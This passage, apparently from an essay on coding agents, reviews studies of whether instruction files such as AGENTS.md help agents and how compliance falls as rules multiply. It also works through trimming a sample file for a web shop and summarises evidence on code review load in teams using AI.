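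The second study, by Lulla and colleagues, emphasizes time and tokens because it has no success rates to report. The two studies still conflict on effort, since Codex did more work with an instruction file in the first and finished sooner with one in the second. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose file covered conventions, architecture and a project description, which left 26 of 89. They also limited the tasks to changes of at most 100 lines. Better files and smaller tasks may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

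Hidden tests also don't check most of what teams put in these files. A refund function that builds a table name from parts still passes if it returns the right amount. The flat success rates are a good reason not to expect an instruction file to make an agent more capable, but they are weak evidence on whether a rule about table names is worth having. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for unusual conventions.

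Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added documents that the agent could open on demand. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each condition:

| What the agent received | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file, always | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

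These differences could be chance too. The test was small, and by Khatri's calculation it would have detected a true gain of 30 points only 57% of the time. The near misses Khatri examined are more informative. In one task, the agent was supposed to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but its code retried after a failure instead. A file of project facts wouldn't have corrected that error of judgement.

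One repository's file, which warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did save time. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This result comes from only five tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex showed no such saving. Still, it suggests that an instruction file helps when it contains a fact the agent would otherwise discover slowly. This explanation would fit both earlier studies better than Khatri's suggestion that they used agents from different companies, because both tested Codex.

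### How compliance falls as rules multiply

In 2025, the benchmark IFScale tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's summary in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), even the best model included only 68% of the words when given 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while other models declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions.

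Newer models still have trouble following every rule at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 requirements for a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked each requirement with a program. The chance of meeting all the requirements fell below 50% at seven requirements for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Asking the model to plan first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or try five times allowed it to handle only one or two more requirements.

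The failures were nearly independent, so the chance of following every instruction is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. Chakrabarti (2026) found in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that the median instruction file holds 39 instructions. If all 39 applied to a task, an agent that follows each one 99% of the time would follow the whole file in 68% of sessions, and one that follows each 95% of the time would do so in 14%. Real sessions should go better than this, because many rules don't apply to a given task, a coding agent can run a program to check its work, and few teams have rules like forbidding a letter of the alphabet.

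The length of the file seems to matter less than the number of rules that apply. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, agents had to put a marker comment in every function. They complied in 60% of functions when the instruction file had 25 lines and in 64% when it had 500. The rule's position in the file made no detectable difference, and neither did a contradicting rule in a second file. The task mattered far more. Compliance was 45% when agents reorganised a sidebar and 71% when they built a new dashboard. The study scored only one rule, so it doesn't measure how many other rules they broke.

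The wording of a rule can matter a great deal. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used a similar marker comment and added the rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks in four wordings. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
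| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A direct instruction was safer than a conditional one for all three models. The benefit of giving a reason depended on the model, so a team whose members use different agents can't assume that one wording suits them all. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences rather than the styles. The rule takes no skill to follow, but even with the best wording, Opus 5 missed at least one function in 22% of sessions.

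Experiments like these use rules the researchers made up, but Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 commits by agents in 268 real repositories. They had a model turn the instructions in each project's file into small checking programs and ran these on the commits. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check this way, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

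A team that spot-checks a few rules could therefore easily miss the ones its agents never follow. The exact shares are uncertain because the median instruction had only three relevant commits, and the researchers found that only 71.3% of the checking programs they sampled were correct. Some of the incorrect programs required more than the instruction did, which makes the agents look worse than they were. The split between instructions that were always followed and those that were never followed still remained among instructions with at least five relevant commits.

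### Cutting an instruction file down

Here is a constructed instruction file for the web shop:

```
# Web shop
This repository contains the code of our online shop.

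## Structure
api/       request handlers
db/        database schema
jobs/      scheduled jobs
payments/  payment code
reports/   sales reports

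## Rules
- Write clean, maintainable code.
- Use snake_case for Python function names.
- If you change the schema, regenerate the types when appropriate.
- Never build a table name from parts.
- Always run all the tests before you finish.
```

And here is what is left after a careful edit:

```
# Web shop
- Run `make db-types` after every schema change.
- Write every table name out in full.
- Test only the folder you changed: `make test DIR=payments`.
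  The full suite takes 25 minutes and runs on the server.
```

The directory listing is gone because an agent can get the same list with one command, and overviews didn't help agents find the right files. "Write clean, maintainable code" doesn't specify an action that an agent could take or a reviewer could check. With the old line about the schema, the agent had to guess which command to run and when. The rule about table names is now a direct instruction instead of a prohibition. The last rule changed most, because agents that followed the old one would have spent 25 minutes running tests after correcting a typo.

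The naming style moves into the settings of a linter. With Ruff, a popular linter for Python, this takes two lines:

```
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["N802"]
```

If an agent now writes a function called `refundOrder`, the linter reports that the name should be lowercase. The check is narrower than the rule it replaces, since it would accept `refundorder`.

The choice between a written rule and a check depends mostly on whether a program can recognise the mistake. A team can also use both. If agents follow a written rule in 78% of cases, as Opus 5 did, and a check catches 90% of the remaining violations, violations get through in only 2.2% of cases. If the team had only the check and agents never followed the rule by themselves, violations would get through in 10% of cases, and agents would have to redo much more of their work. Using both can therefore make sense for an important rule.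 For snake_case, which most Python programmers use anyway, the linter is enough.

An automated check won't work for a rule like "ask before you change how refunds work", because a program can't tell which changes count. Voria and colleagues cautiously suggest moving workflow rules, such as the format of commit messages, into hooks and server checks. In their data, agents followed workflow rules least often, although there were too few of these rules to be sure.

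An instruction file that someone has cut down will probably grow again. Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories and found that the typical file more than tripled in length. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. About two thirds of the deletions happened when someone rewrote most of a file at once, and the rewritten files then grew faster than they had before.

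Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there and don't dare to remove it. In an artificial test, one model maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds, and another carried them out. When the first model had notes on why it had added each instruction, the set ended up 1.4% larger than necessary, compared with 211.3% without notes. The results were equally good, and the second model never saw the notes. The web shop could similarly record its reasons for each rule in the decision records, where they take up no context until someone wants to delete a rule.

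### What published team guides recommend

Atomic Object's guide, by Colthorp, is about teams rather than individual programmers. It recommends two short cycles a week instead of the usual sprint of several weeks. The whole team meets at the start of each cycle to plan and at the end to review. In between, some people write specifications for the next cycle while others direct agents on the current one. Colthorp argues that the cycles should be short because a team with agents produces more in a week than its members can keep coherent.

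OpenAI, HumanLayer and Thoughtworks have published advice that differs mainly in how much code people should read:

| | What the team writes down | Automatic checks | Do people read the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Object | Specifications, decisions and domain rules, in the repository | Tests, fast checks and review agents | The team reviews choices, risks and the working product twice a week |
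| OpenAI | A short AGENTS.md, plans and design documents | Linters and tests that enforce the architecture | Only if they want to |
| HumanLayer | Research and plans, then types and function signatures | A nightly linter run with one small fix | Yes, after the team tried not reading it |
| Thoughtworks (Böckeler) | As little as the task needs | Useful for structure, but they don't show that the software does the right thing | Böckeler preferred reviewing code to reviewing long specifications |

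All four want people to settle important decisions before an agent builds on them, and none relies on instructions alone.

The disagreement about reading code reflects the companies' histories. HumanLayer had to archive a codebase that nobody read, while OpenAI's codebase was still growing when its team wrote about it. Colthorp draws on Atomic Object's client projects, and Böckeler draws on trying out tools and examining OpenAI's account. None of this experience comes from a comparison of similar teams that worked under different rules.

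### Review load and other effects on whole teams

DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, reported that 90% of developers used AI in 2025. Google also sells coding agents. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Neither figure measures whether a team's software got better or its work got easier.

Records of what teams did are better evidence, and most of them concern pull requests, the changes programmers submit for review. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers at its customers. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the median review time was 441.5% higher, or more than five times as long, when AI use was high. Teams also merged 31.3% more changes without any review. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything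 else that changed at those companies.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes in public repositories were reviewed less often than people's, though the gap was narrowing. Agents' changes also had a shorter median time to merge in every month of the study.

The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

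It approached the goal in the tenth month. To separate the effect of the tools from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level as the developer used the tools more. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the gain in older ones could be due to chance.

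Reviewers had to absorb the extra work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

If the median size is a fair guide, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines as before. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment, and by the end nearly a third of changes had no human review. A rule that people must read all the code would have required many more reviewers or fewer changes.

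At this company, changes made with AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That is the opposite of the pattern in public repositories. The public figures aren't adjusted in these ways, and many of the agents' changes there may have been easier.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after a change made with AI, developers were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company saw no sudden drop in quality when people reviewed less. But the researchers had no data on defects or outages, and undoing a change only helps when someone can identify the change at fault. The problems in HumanLayer's four processes came from many changes that each looked acceptable, and probably wouldn't have shown up in a count of reverted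 changes.
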